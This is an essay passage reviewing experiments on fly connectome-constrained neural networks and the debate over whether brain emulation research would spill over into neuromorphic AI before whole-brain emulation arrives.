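An earlier test, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026), found no advantage in using the wiring of the fly's motion circuits. At first, a network with the real wiring seemed to learn much faster than a random one, but both had started from settings trained on the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the gap in accuracy disappeared. Rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections also did just as well as the real one. But the test was weak, because training lasted only five or ten steps and the rewiring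 left at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring in place. It made 250,000 swaps, each moving two connections, in a network of 1.5 million connections.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the fly's real wiring did better on visual tasks than randomised networks that used similarly little wiring. Evolution had to limit the amount of wiring, but a programmer has much less reason to, so the best network for a fly may not be the best for a computer.

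Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, offers an explanation for some of these conflicts. Modellers often tune the values that a connectome leaves out until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the rewired version. Tuning each version separately is fairer, but the best settings may not occur in any real fly. In a model of the fly's learning centre, the real output wiring beat shuffled wiring by 9 percentage points when Liu tuned each separately, but lost by 9 when the settings also had to fit measurements from real flies. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, so the fault probably lies in the model.

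Two findings held up in every version of the test. Learning works better when reward and punishment have separate dopamine signals, and the fly's sense of direction depends on the layout of its compass circuit, whose cells form a ring. Engineers could use either idea without copying the rest of the fly's wiring. By the same standard, the advantage in Cho's experiments is still provisional, because the rewired networks were trained with the real network's settings rather than their own.

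### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

If researchers can extract useful principles from part of a brain, AI developers may use them long before anyone emulates a whole one. Bostrom predicted this in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. He thought emulation research would probably spill over into "neuromorphic AI", which borrows elements from biology without being biologically realistic, before it produced even a crude emulation. He considered this undesirable because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) gives the example of a system with human patterns of thought but no human motives. According to Eth, a physicist who compared the routes in 2017, Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as less safe than either emulation or AI designed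 from scratch.

Sandberg was less worried in 2010. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he suggested that insights from emulation might set off AI development. He thought this could be relatively good, because the AI would arrive early, while a shortage of hardware still limited it.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that the danger depends on the order of the research. They thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start, though they called this a weaker prediction than their others. Scanning early would also leave AI developers with fewer brain algorithms to borrow beforehand, and it was this borrowing that worried Bostrom.

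The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the worry furthest. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers would take the useful parts. One reply is that the danger depends on which parts of the brain are understood. The cortex seems to run one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would want. Human drives such as compassion depend on thousands of small, idiosyncratic groups of cells elsewhere, and a wiring map could help researchers find the ones that matter for making AI kind. On this view, a whole-brain map would add little to what smaller studies already show about the cortex. The author answers that a project that emulates a person must have captured the powerful parts along the way.

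By late 2026, AI systems could write software, prove new theorems and carry out research, and nobody had made them by copying a brain. Bostrom was right in a loose sense, since these systems are neural networks and many learn from rewards, two features of the brain he listed as already known. But those ideas came from decades-old neuroscience and psychology, and the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from engineering. AI developers never needed the spillover from emulation research that he feared, so his prediction remains largely untested.

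Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, expected brain emulations to arrive, if ever, in the distant future or after human-level general AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, describes a suggestion from Bostrom's book that emulations arriving before AI might make the later change to AI less explosive. If AI comes first, emulations cannot have this effect, and much of the debate about it loses its point.

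Very capable AI could speed up emulation by taking over the design work and the tracing, but much of the rest has to happen in sequence in a laboratory. Preparing tissue takes weeks, and neurons grown in a dish need months to mature before they can be used to study learning. A scan destroys the brain, so a careful project would emulate a mouse and check that the emulation could learn before risking a person. Even with unlimited money, this work would be hard to fit into a year, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. An emulation is therefore unlikely to supply the algorithms for the first AI to match people.

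A learning algorithm found through emulation might still help to improve later AI systems. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, while large language models train on trillions. A method that closed even part of that gap would be valuable to AI developers. But researchers may find one without studying brains at all, and experiments on small pieces of cortex could reveal the brain's method long before an emulation does.

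### How AI helps to build emulations

AI currently helps emulation research more than emulation research helps AI. It traces neurons and helps fit models. Without the wiring map, Lappalainen and colleagues would have had well over a million unknown connection strengths. The map cut the unknowns to 734, and deep learning could then adjust them together by calculating how each one affected the error. General-purpose AI also helps with programming. Cho and colleagues used OpenAI's tools to develop the program that generated their language data.

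But a network can learn to do a task well without working the way the brain does. The 50 fly models fell into three groups according to how one type of T4 cell behaved. In the group with the lowest average error, the cell preferred upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In another group it preferred downward motion, yet the average error was less than half a percent higher. In the third it had no preference. The essay against emulation research predicts the same problem in models of human brains, because machine learning used to fill gaps in a model will more easily find something that works than something human. The result may be a more capable AI but a worse copy.

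Recordings can show which models are right. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which that T4 cell preferred upward motion, those models also correctly predicted the responses of two cell types that feed into it. One measurement can therefore settle several unknowns, but someone has to make it in a living brain, which is rarely possible in people.
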